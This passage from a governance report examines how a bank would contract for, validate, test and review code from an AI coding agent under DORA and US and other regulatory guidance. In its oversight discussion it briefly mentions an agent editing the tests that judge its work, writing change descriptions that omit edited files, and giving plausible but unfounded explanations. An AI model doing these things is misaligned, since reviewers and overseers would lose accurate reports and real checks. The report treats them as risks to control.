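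For infringing code, vendors do often promise to defend a customer if someone claims that the tool's output copies their work. The exceptions need careful reading, because the promise may offer little protection if it lapses when the customer modifies the output or combines it with other material. Developers almost always edit generated code and add it to an existing program.

Finally, the contract should require the vendor to return or destroy Larkmoor's data when the contract ends, and to give Larkmoor enough notice to carry out its exit plan. The agencies also mention escrow, in which a neutral party holds a program's source code and releases it to the customer if the vendor fails. Escrow works for a conventional program that the bank could run on its own computers, but a coding agent's source code is of limited use without access to a model, which the tool vendor may have no right to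 hand over.

### DORA and the vendors' standard terms

The American terms are suggestions, whereas DORA makes many of its terms compulsory for banks in the EU. Under Article 28, a bank remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses an outside technology supplier. It must investigate the supplier before signing and be able to end the contract in cases such as a serious breach, evidence that the supplier manages its technology risks poorly, or an arrangement that prevents the supervisor from overseeing the bank. Before a bank signs a contract that supports a critical or important function, Article 29 requires it to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service.

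Article 30 sets two levels of contract requirements. Every contract for a technology service must describe the service, name the regions or countries where the supplier will process data, and require the supplier to protect and return that data, help in an incident, and cooperate with supervisors. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include precise performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, tested contingency plans, rights of access and inspection for the bank and its supervisor, and a transition period at the end. Larkmoor's ranking of the tool therefore also determines how much it can demand from the vendor.

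The table compares DORA with the standard business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025. Both companies sell coding agents and supply models to other vendors. Vendors often revise their standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate different ones.

| Subject | DORA | Standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the bank's code | No specific rule, only a general duty to protect data | The supplier may not do it unless the customer agrees |
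| Audit | Full access and inspection, but only for critical or important functions | Mainly reports by outside auditors |
| Where processing happens | The contract names regions or countries, and the supplier announces changes in advance | Published lists of subcontractors |
| Cost of faulty code | No rule | The supplier pays at most about twelve months' fees |
| Infringing code | No rule | The supplier defends the customer, except where the customer modified the output or combined it with other material |
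| Leaving | Minimum notice, and a transition period for critical or important functions | Ordinary termination rights |

Inspection is the largest gap. A bank that uses a coding agent for a critical or important function would need more than these standard terms, and some technology companies, including Microsoft, offer regulated customers an extra agreement for this purpose. DORA also has gaps, which are perhaps more surprising. The EU wrote the regulation with cloud computing and similar services in mind, so a contract can meet every requirement of Article 30 without mentioning training, system prompts or responsibility for defective code.

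### The banks' complaint about bargaining power

A bank may not be able to get the contract terms it wants. In their May 2026 report, the Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors say banks depend on a handful of cloud companies and model developers. They argue that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere" and so have no leverage to obtain test results, audit rights or maps of subcontractors. Small vendors can be just as frustrating, because many have never dealt with a bank and don't know what it is obliged to ask.

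The complaint fits model suppliers better than tool vendors. Many companies sell coding tools, and a bank with thousands of developers is a valuable customer. MUFG avoided the negotiation by building its own tool. But most tools run on models from the same few suppliers, so a bank that changes vendors may still depend on the same fourth party and have no better information about it.

The trade groups also blame incentives for how unevenly examiners apply the guidance. They say an examiner faces almost no consequences for demanding too much documentation but may damage their career by missing a serious risk. They call examiners' behavior a rational response to these incentives and doubt that training alone would change it. No examiner data support this account, but it is plausible and would explain why an examiner might ask a bank for a document that its vendor has never produced.

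The paper proposes central training for examiners based on case studies, and a channel through which a bank could question an examiner's reading of the guidance without filing a formal appeal. Banks could also report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, and the agencies could use these reports to decide which companies to examine directly under the Bank Service Company Act. The paper does not recommend relying on that law immediately, because examiners are short of time and it is unclear which vendors the law covers. It also proposes that examiners give more weight to a bank's "circuit breakers", meaning its ability to detect a failure, isolate the system and carry on another way.

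Another proposal is a "common app", a standard set of vendor information that every bank could use. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a plan from August 2026, goes further and proposes a body to certify the reusable parts of these checks, leaving each bank to make the judgments specific to it. For coding tools, such a body could examine a vendor's security, finances and subcontractors once for hundreds of banks. Larkmoor would still have to judge whether the agent is safe with the permissions Larkmoor has given it.

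The groups' most controversial request is that supervisors not criticise a bank for failing to obtain information that no vendor will sell it. Seven months earlier, New York's Department of Financial Services had told the firms it regulates that they may not delegate responsibility for complying with its cybersecurity rules to a supplier, and that it had seen firms outsource important security duties without proper oversight. The trade groups accept that a bank stays responsible, but they disagree with the department about what should happen when the bank cannot obtain information.

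For coding tools, the stricter position seems stronger. Larkmoor can't make a model supplier disclose its training data, so it is pointless for an examiner to insist on seeing it. But the bank can decide how much to entrust to a product it doesn't understand. For instance, it could refuse to give the agent access to the payment systems, and an examiner can fairly ask why it did not.

### The proposed replacement for the 2023 guidance

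The OCC's *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025) asked community banks about their difficulties with contract negotiations, fees and due diligence. On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, proposed guidance to replace the 2023 text. Comments were originally due by 16 November, but the regulators extended the deadline to 16 December, as reported in Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in place until the agencies adopt a final version.

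The proposal would give the trade groups some of what they wanted. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and a departure from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. Banks could rely on shared arrangements such as consortiums and standard-setting bodies, but they would still be liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities.

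The proposal would also remove the detailed factors for negotiating contracts, which the groups had asked to keep and which banks at the roundtable said they showed to reluctant vendors. Larkmoor would have a weaker argument with its vendor, though more freedom in dealing with its examiner. A European bank can say that the law forbids it to sign without certain terms, and a vendor that wants European banks as customers has to take that seriously. The roundtable participants who criticised DORA's prescriptiveness may have undervalued this advantage.

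The proposal would also drop the concept of critical activities. According to Morrison Foerster, the closest equivalent would be a "higher-risk" relationship, one whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. This test suits a payment processor better than a coding agent, because an agent's faulty code can do harm while the service is running normally. However, the proposal also directs banks to consider the size and likelihood of the potential harm.

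The agencies have shown more willingness to deal directly with core service providers, the companies that run the central account systems of many smaller banks. They issued a statement on these firms the same day as the proposal. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that the agencies planned more supervisory oversight of the firms, which they said sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Banks make much the same complaint about AI suppliers, but the statement is about core providers.

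## Testing the AI model before approval and after it changes

A contract can require the tool vendor to announce a new model, but Larkmoor still has to check whether that model writes good code. Banks use model risk management to answer such questions, and Larkmoor can borrow much of it even though the US guidance excludes generative AI. But Larkmoor has to adapt nearly every step because it can't inspect the agent's model or stop the supplier from changing it.

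### Whether a code generator is a model

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC replaced their guidance on model risk for the first time since 2011. Bankers call the old text SR 11-7 and the new one SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve's numbering, while the OCC calls the new one Bulletin 2026-13. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative technique that uses statistical, economic or financial theories "to process input data into quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory.

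A credit scorecard clearly fits the definition, because it turns an applicant's income and payment history into a probability of default. A coding agent turns a request into a program, and Larkmoor acts only on the finished code. Someone could argue that the underlying model does produce estimates, since at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, but nobody at the bank sees those probabilities or uses them to make decisions. The 2011 definition raised the same difficulty, because it accepted qualitative inputs but required quantitative output.

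The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning, such as a conventional fraud detector, stays in scope.

### What the exclusion leaves in force

In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools are still subject to the general expectations for banks. For Larkmoor's agent, those include supplier risk, information security and the ban on unsafe or unsound practices. The credit and capital models the agent helps write also remain in scope.

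Even for those models, the agencies say they will not criticise a bank just for not complying with the new guidance, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a legal violation or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies also plan to issue a request for information, a formal call for comments, on model risk and banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised it "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described it as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Meanwhile, OCC examiners have the November framework, which Morrison Foerster summarise as saying that some model risk principles "may be instructive"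 for AI.

### The British and Canadian definitions

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines a model more broadly in SS1/23. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions also does so in Guideline E-23.

| | United States, SR 26-2 | United Kingdom, SS1/23 | Canada, E-23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect from | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
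| What a model produces | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results of any kind |
| Generative AI | Excluded | No exclusion | AI and machine learning methods included |
| Aimed at | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |

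The same coding agent is therefore outside the scope of the American guidance, arguably within the scope of the British guidance and, from May 2027, very probably within the scope of the Canadian guidance. A British bank could still argue that the agent is out of scope because it applies no statistical theory to a banking question, but the bank can't exclude the agent just because its output is text.

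Including the agent does not require a full validation, since both supervisors let a bank do less for a lower-risk model. The bank would still have to list the agent, rate it, give it an owner and justify the lighter treatment. If Larkmoor had branches in all three countries, keeping one file that satisfies the Canadian supervisor would probably be easier than explaining to three sets of examiners why the same tool counts as a model in Toronto but not in New York.

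### The debate over the exclusion

In October 2025 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the White House that the 2011 guidance was ill-suited to modern AI. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*, the institute warned that outdated frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity. The institute's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the complaint has merit, because a validator who has to document a language model's theory and development data will find most of that information unavailable. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article from June 2026, adds that the technology may be changing too fast for any fixed framework.

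American Banker's earlier opinion article on the guidance takes the opposing side but agrees that the 2011 framework fitted language models badly and that the OCC was right to remove it. It sees the danger in not replacing the framework. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and a duty to monitor. Agents can work in networks, where one agent's output becomes another's input and a mistake passes from agent to agent with nobody clearly responsible for it. The article predicts that examiners will still ask about testing and independent challenge, and that banks will have no agreed text on which to base their answers.

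Others disagree about who should fill the gap. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the banking agencies. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026).

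The exclusion probably does less harm for coding tools than for an AI system that talks to customers. A customer acts on a chatbot's wrong answer immediately, whereas an agent's finished code normally passes tests and a human review before anyone depends on it. But the exclusion does weaken Larkmoor's risk function. When the risk function asks for three weeks to test a new version, the engineering division can reply that no supervisor requires this, and the risk function then has to persuade the division that the testing is worthwhile.

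### Validating Larkmoor's agent

If Larkmoor accepts the risk function's view and voluntarily applies the April guidance to its agent, validation will have three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The agencies also want "effective challenge" from objective experts throughout a model's life.

Conceptual soundness means that the model's design makes sense for its purpose. With a scorecard, validators read why the developers chose each piece of data and check, for example, that missed payments raise the estimated risk. The agencies accept that for some models it is more practical to use interpretability measures, which are attempts to show what drives an output, or to compare the model with others. Larkmoor's validators have no theory from which to conclude that the agent will handle public holidays correctly, but they can check which tasks the bank gives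 it, what instructions and files come with them, and what happens when the agent is wrong. If the agent can edit the tests that judge its work, the design is faulty whichever model it runs on. The validators can also compare the agent with a competing tool by giving both the same tasks.

The agencies recognise that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, but still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design and development data. A bank buying a scorecard may be able to negotiate for this information. But even a complete copy of a large language model would give Larkmoor only billions of numbers, with no explanation that a validator could check line by line. Access would help in more modest ways. The bank could freeze the version and repeat a failed run under identical conditions. It could check whether the training data included the test tasks.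 It could also read the model's full reasoning text, which some suppliers only summarise for customers.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. A lender can check a credit model by waiting a year and counting the defaults. For code, Larkmoor has to choose substitutes for such outcomes, and its closed tickets are a good source. Validators restore the code as it stood before a developer fixed the standing-order fault, give the agent the original ticket, and run tests that the developer's fix passes. They must remove the later code history, or the agent may find the developer's fix and copy it. They should also keep some tests where the agent can't read them.

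An overall pass rate can hide poor results on one kind of task. If three quarters of the test tasks concern web pages and the rest concern interest calculations, a model that passes 90% of the web page tasks and 50% of the interest calculations scores 80% overall. Tests also miss some faults, such as a security hole in a program that otherwise works, so validators need to read a sample of the successful attempts.

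Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. Many banks' validators are statisticians, so Larkmoor would need experienced programmers who do not report to the engineering division. A second AI model can help look for mistakes, but models from different suppliers learned from much of the same public code and may miss the same things. Standing may be the hardest requirement to meet, because once 2,000 developers depend on the agent, a validator who rejects the new version is asking them all to stay on an old one that the supplier may be about to withdraw.

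Larkmoor could monitor the agent by running a fixed set of tasks every week and recording how often reviewers reject its changes or the bank has to reverse them. It needs to log the model version with each result, where the vendor discloses it. It should also decide in advance what rejection and reversal rates would lead it to restrict the agent, because people who like the agent will otherwise probably dismiss a bad month as unusual.

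### How an approval goes out of date

Validators can approve only the version of a product they tested. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that conventional model risk management assumes a model stays the same until someone at the bank changes it. But a language model's provider can change the model without any action by the bank, which can make an earlier validation obsolete.

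A model supplier may release a new model under a new name, or it may point a general name such as "latest" to a newer version. Suppliers usually offer dated versions that customers can keep using, but in a coding tool, the vendor may choose the version instead of the customer.

A dated version is available only until the supplier retires it. Anthropic, for instance, has promised at least 60 days' notice in its published policy. If Larkmoor's validators take three months to validate an important model, the supplier could retire the old version before they have approved its replacement.

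An agent's instructions can also change. The tool vendor can edit its system prompt, and the bank's own developers can edit the file of standing instructions that many agents read from the code store at the start of each task. If all 2,000 developers can edit that file, any one of them can change the agent's behaviour for a whole team by adding "do not spend time on rare cases". This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because Larkmoor can put the file through the same approval as code.

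Editor extensions often update themselves unless an administrator turns this off. Larkmoor could block automatic updates and distribute each version after testing it. That would delay security fixes and control only the part of the product on the laptop. The vendor could still change the part that runs on its servers at any time.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose using the bank's list of agents to control which ones can run. An agent without a current validation could not run, and software would regularly check with the provider which model version was in use. A version change would automatically alter the agent's status, and a failed validation would also block every agent that relied on the failed one. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The simulation shows that the rules work as designed, but not that a bank could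 operate under them. At Larkmoor, applying them strictly could block every developer from using the tool whenever the supplier released a model. Version checks also cannot detect a change that the supplier does not label.

### Two cases of coding tools getting worse

A model's answers can change without a new version label. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three overlapping infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.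 Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes the other case, in which Anthropic changed the coding tool itself. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten users' wait, then reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, so the agent seemed forgetful until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter. It had found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

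The model's name stayed the same throughout both episodes, so a bank that had validated the model in July 2025 or February 2026 would have had no reason to review it again. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the details, and other vendors may have had similar faults and not disclosed them. Anthropic could examine its own servers and prompts, yet it still took weeks to find the causes. Larkmoor would have only the agent's output and its own developers' complaints, which it should at least collect and count.

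### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the agent completed 80% of Larkmoor's test tasks with the old version, and the bank wants to know whether an update has reduced this to 75%. On 1,000 tasks, that would mean 50 more failures. Chance also affects the results, because some sets of tasks are harder than others and the agent may answer the same request differently each time.

Statisticians set two error rates before such a test. At 5% significance, the bank accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent tasks, n, for each version:

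n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old success rate, p₂ is the new one, and p̄ is their average. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the chosen significance level and 0.8416 for the chosen power. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the average is 0.775 and the two square roots are 0.5906 and 0.5895. The expression in brackets is 1.6536, and its square is 2.734. Dividing that by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 1,094 tasks per version, or 2,188 in all.

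| Fall in success rate | Tasks needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| From 80% to 70% | 294 |
| From 80% to 75% | 1,094 |
| From 80% to 77% | 2,943 |
| From 80% to 78% | 6,510 |

If Larkmoor tested each version on 100 tasks, it would detect the fall to 75% only about 13% of the time. If the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually found was a fall from 80% to 77%, a bank would have needed almost 3,000 tasks per version to detect it reliably.

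The tasks have to be independent. Running the same ticket 1,094 times would show only how the agent handles that ticket, and 50 variations on the standing-order fault provide far less evidence than 50 different faults. If an engineer needs two hours to prepare and check a task, 1,094 tasks take 2,188 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Running them takes much less work, though the bank has to replace some regularly as its systems change.

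Larkmoor can reduce the number of tasks it needs by giving both versions the same tasks and looking only at those where the result changed. Suppose 7.5% of tasks passed before and fail now, while 2.5% failed before and pass now. The pass rate still falls by five percentage points, but about 312 tasks would be enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller if the agent's results vary a lot from run to run, because many results will change by chance.

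Frequent updates also create more chances for false results. If Larkmoor tests twelve updates a year at 5% significance and none of them changes performance, it still has a 46% chance that at least one test will wrongly show an improvement or a decline. Larkmoor could require stronger evidence each time, but it would then have to use more tasks or miss more real declines.

The bank could also learn from live work. If the agent wrote half of Larkmoor's 1,000 daily changes, reviewers would see more than 1,094 of its changes in three days. But these changes aren't a controlled sample, because developers may try harder tasks on a new model and reviewers may be stricter with it. A bank that relies on live results also discovers the decline only after using the code. It can limit the damage by giving the update to 50 developers first, though they would take much longer to produce enough changes.

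Rare, serious failures need a different calculation. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) gives an upper limit on the failure rate when testing finds no failures. After n independent trials without a failure, a bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is about 22% after 12 trials, and it takes 299 trials to bring it below 1%. At 500 agent-written changes a day, even a 1% rate would mean five serious failures daily.

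Larkmoor can realistically test for large declines before it adopts an update, and perhaps for moderate ones a few times a year. Small declines will often go undetected. When the bank sets its reviews and its limits on the agent, it should assume that the current version may be somewhat worse than the one it approved.

### When the agent writes a credit model

The exclusion covers the coding agent but not everything it produces. If an analyst at Larkmoor asks the agent to translate a credit scorecard from an old programming language into Python, the scorecard is still in scope because it is a traditional statistical model.

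Ahmadi Achachlouei built a synthetic scorecard with deliberate faults of the kind such a translation could introduce. The scorecard sorts customers into three bands by how much of their credit limit they use, with boundaries at 30% and 80%. In one faulty version, the code put a customer at exactly 80% into the middle band instead of the top one. This understated the probability of default by 4.6 percentage points and raised the customer's score by 11.5 points. The scorecard still declined the customer, so a test that compared only the decisions would have passed. In another version, a wrong weight raised a customer's score from 536 to 561, above the cut-off of 550, so the scorecard accepted someone it should have declined.

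The boundary fault is easy to make because a popular Python function for sorting values into bands puts a value exactly on a boundary into the lower band by default, while the original program may have put it into the upper one. If Larkmoor also uses the probability to calculate how much capital to hold against losses, the understatement matters even when no lending decision changes.

Validators often check an implementation by writing a second one and comparing the results. This works less well if the same agent writes both, because it may misread the specification the same way twice. Ahmadi Achachlouei found a simpler form of this problem in an early release of the test program, where the deployed scorecard reused the reference code it was supposed to be checked against. Larkmoor could have a person write the second version from the specification, or at least choose the test cases by hand,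 including values on and just beside each boundary.

An agent that builds a new model also makes modelling decisions. It may drop applicants with no recorded income, merge two types of employment or cap unusually large debts. The April guidance describes assessing and documenting such choices as part of validation. A validator can ask a developer who made these choices to explain them, but a developer who only accepted a finished program may have no explanation because nobody considered the question. Larkmoor could require a written list of every exclusion and adjustment, with the number of records affected, and have validators recalculate those numbers from the raw data instead of relying on the agent's summary.

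A more indirect change may never reach the validators. For example, the agent might edit a program that supplies the scorecard with data so that the program records a missing income as zero. The scorecard's own code is unchanged, so change management treats the edit as an ordinary software change, and the reviewer may not know that a credit model depends on the program. To catch such changes, the bank has to record which programs supply data to its models and send the model's owner any changes to those programs as well.

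### A study of AI in model validation

Developers and banks have also proposed using agents in the validators' own work. Ahmadi Achachlouei's November 2026 study is about how to measure whether this helps. A bank that introduces an agent usually digitises its records and automates its routine tests at the same time. If the bank then compares the result with its old manual process, it credits the agent with improvements that would have happened anyway.

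Under the proposed remedy, the bank compares its current manual practice with an automated workflow that uses fixed tests and no language model, and with the same workflow plus one agent task. The bank credits the agent with detecting a fault only if the automated workflow had not already reported it. If a fixed test could catch that kind of fault, the bank still credits the agent, but adds the test to the workflow before the next round. The agent may propose findings, but it may never waive a test or approve a model.

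To try out the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of the synthetic scorecard. Four contained a total of five faults, of which the automated workflow reported three, and two were clean. Five simple programs then played the part of the validator. One gave ideal answers, and each of the others had a characteristic weakness:

| Scripted validator | Faults found, of 5 | Found beyond the automated workflow, of 2 | What the stricter scoring revealed |
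| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 5 | 2 | No errors |
| Repeats what the workflow reported | 3 | 0 | Nothing new |
| Escalates every case | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms on 14 harmless differences |
| Believes the model's developers | 3 | 0 | Accepted all 3 false statements |

The four weak validators tie at three out of five on a simple count of faults, and the automated workflow had already found all three. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automated test that caught a fourth fault, the program that only repeats the workflow's findings rose to four, though its code had not changed.

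The study used no language model, so it gives no evidence about whether AI agents are good validators. The author wrote the faults, the scripted validators and the scoring rules, all for one kind of scorecard. The results show that the scoring can distinguish weaknesses that a simple count hides, at least when the right answers are known. The history of the test program may be more useful to Larkmoor. Three earlier versions passed all their own checks, in one case 62 out of 62, yet together contained nine defects that made the evaluation misleading. One defect was that any answer in the correct format received credit, even if it was wrong.

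The study also includes a test of whether an agent is worth its cost. The bank divides the agent's fixed cost by the number of validations, adds the running cost per validation, and divides the total by the hourly cost of staff. The result is the number of hours the agent must save on each validation to break even, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work. With a fixed cost of $100,000, a running cost of $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save more than 67 hours per validation if the bank uses it for ten validations, or 14 hours if it uses it for fifty.

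## Reviewing and releasing code that AI has written

Larkmoor's model tests show roughly how often the agent succeeds, but the bank relies on change management to determine whether a particular change is correct. Most of those checks date from when people wrote every change.

### One change from request to live system

Larkmoor's payments team opens a ticket for the standing-order fault, asking for payments due on a public holiday to go out on the previous working day. The ticket is two lines long because the team expects the developer to ask about anything unclear, such as which country's holidays count for payments abroad. An agent can ask too, but it often picks an answer and continues without checking.

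Suppose the agent takes "previous working day" to mean the previous weekday. In Britain, where Good Friday and Easter Monday are both public holidays, a payment due on the Monday would then go out on the Friday, when the banks are closed. The new automated tests would miss the error because the agent wrote them from the same reading of the ticket, so they check for a Friday payment. People also make this mistake when they test their own code. Some banks have separate testers who work from the ticket, and those testers now have to keep up with an agent.

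The next step is a security scan, which searches the code for dangerous patterns, such as a customer's input pasted straight into a database command, and compares outside components with lists of known flaws. The scan is much worse at detecting missing safeguards, such as a check that the customer owns the account. The bank has relied on the author's training to prevent those omissions.

In peer review, a second developer reads the change and can ask the author why it works the way it does. A hesitant answer suggests that the code needs a closer look. If an agent wrote the code, the developer who prompted it may not know the answer, and the agent will produce a plausible reason on request, whether or not that reason had anything to do with the code. Reviewers also look harder at untidy work, because a person in a hurry tends to be careless in several ways at once. Untidiness is a less useful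 warning sign in an agent's code, which is usually just as neat when it is wrong.

For a sensitive system, someone outside the team then approves the release. This approver rarely reads the code and relies on a description of what the change does and what could go wrong. A developer who signs the description has a reason to get it right, but an agent can write one that reads well and omits a file it edited.

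Larkmoor releases the change in stages, perhaps to 1% of customers first, and watches for errors before extending it. This works whether a person or an AI wrote the code, provided few changes go out together. If forty go out in the same stage and failed payments rise, any of the forty could be the cause. A staged release in February would also not reveal the Easter fault.

The last safeguard is rollback, which means restoring the previous version. This is easy at first but harder once later changes depend on the faulty one, which happens sooner when agents write code quickly. Someone also has to understand the change well enough to judge whether it is safe to remove, possibly outside working hours.

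### Who counts as the author

To apply segregation of duties to an agent's change, the bank has to decide who made it. For Larkmoor, it makes sense to name the developer who prompted the agent. The developer chose the task, could have stopped it and, unlike the agent, can answer to an examiner and be fired.

If an AI agent submits changes under its own account, the bank's code platform lists the agent as the author, and the developer who prompted it can approve them. The record then shows two names even though one person requested and released the change. A dishonest developer could use this gap to approve his own fraud. DORA's technical standards require the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. A developer who prompts an agent is at least requesting the change, so a European bank would struggle to defend this arrangement.

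Larkmoor can fix this by recording who prompted each agent-written change and barring that person from approving it. The agent's account must not be able to approve or release anything either. For tasks that a timer or another agent starts, the bank has to name an owner in advance.

Reviewers can also end up helping to write the code they review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of AI-generated and human-written changes in public projects on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. People reviewing AI-generated changes were often steering the agent instead of giving a separate judgment. If a Larkmoor reviewer tells the agent to rewrite the holiday calculation and then approves the rewrite, nobody has reviewed it independently. At least for payments, a third person should review such changes.

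A second AI cannot be the reviewer if the developer can edit its instructions, because the developer then controls both the change and its review. If the risk function controls the instructions, the AI reviewer is a real obstacle to fraud. But a dishonest developer might run the same model privately and keep rewording the change until it passed, which would be harder with a colleague who remembered the earlier attempts. Larkmoor would do better to treat an AI reviewer as a very good scanner and still require a second person to review the code.

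### How much a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer catches fewer honest mistakes if the two reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Suppose each misses 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, of defects get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed, 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%, get past both. Out of 50 defects a day, six would get through instead of two.

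Testing the second reviewer alone would not show how well it catches defects the first reviewer missed. A reviewer who misses 60% of those defects can miss only 20% overall if it finds 90% of the defects the first reviewer caught. Larkmoor has to test the second reviewer on defects that got past the first, for instance by planting known faults in practice code changes.

Some evidence suggests that different models share weaknesses. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave identical prompts for automation scripts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Every script had exploitable flaws. Of the 17 types of flaw, 14 appeared in code from at least two of the products and nine in code from all three. The scripts were checked with Claude Code, so the count omits any flaws it tends to overlook. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's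 models, so two of the products may use closely related models. Models that write the same flaws won't necessarily overlook them when reviewing code, but a bank shouldn't assume that using a second supplier brings the figure down to 4%.

### Fifteen minutes for each change

Larkmoor has 250 reviewer-hours a day for 1,000 changes, or 15 minutes per change. If agents double the number of changes and Larkmoor adds no reviewers, each change gets 7.5 minutes.

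Going back to 15-minute reviews would take 500 hours a day. That is only 15 minutes for each of the 2,000 developers, but most of them don't know most systems. If 100 senior people do the reviewing now, at two and a half hours a day each, their share would rise to five hours.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes they merged within a year. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI. They subtracted the general trend, which they estimated from colleagues whose AI use did not change at the time.

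Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused. The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half of all changes. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61. If Larkmoor's changes grew at the same rate while review time halved, its reviewers would spend about 7 seconds on each line instead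 of about 26.

A bank can make its platform block any change that lacks a human approval, so it would probably see more silent approvals rather than more unreviewed changes. Silent approvals are harder to spot, because a supervisor reading Larkmoor's records would see a name and a time on every change.

This company may be a worse case than most banks because it put no limit on spending for AI tools and much of its code was new. AI adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A bank whose ledgers run on code from the 1980s may therefore have fewer additional changes to review. Evidence from open-source projects is also less stark. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in public AI projects reviewed about 80%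 of changes without traces of AI. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. This gap disappeared after the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts caused it.

### Reverts and releases

Despite the thinner review, the share of changes that the company later reverted declined slightly. This is decent evidence against a large increase in plainly broken code, because developers normally revert a change within days when something visibly stops working. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers followed AI-written changes with extra bug fixes within two weeks, though they call that link only suggestive.

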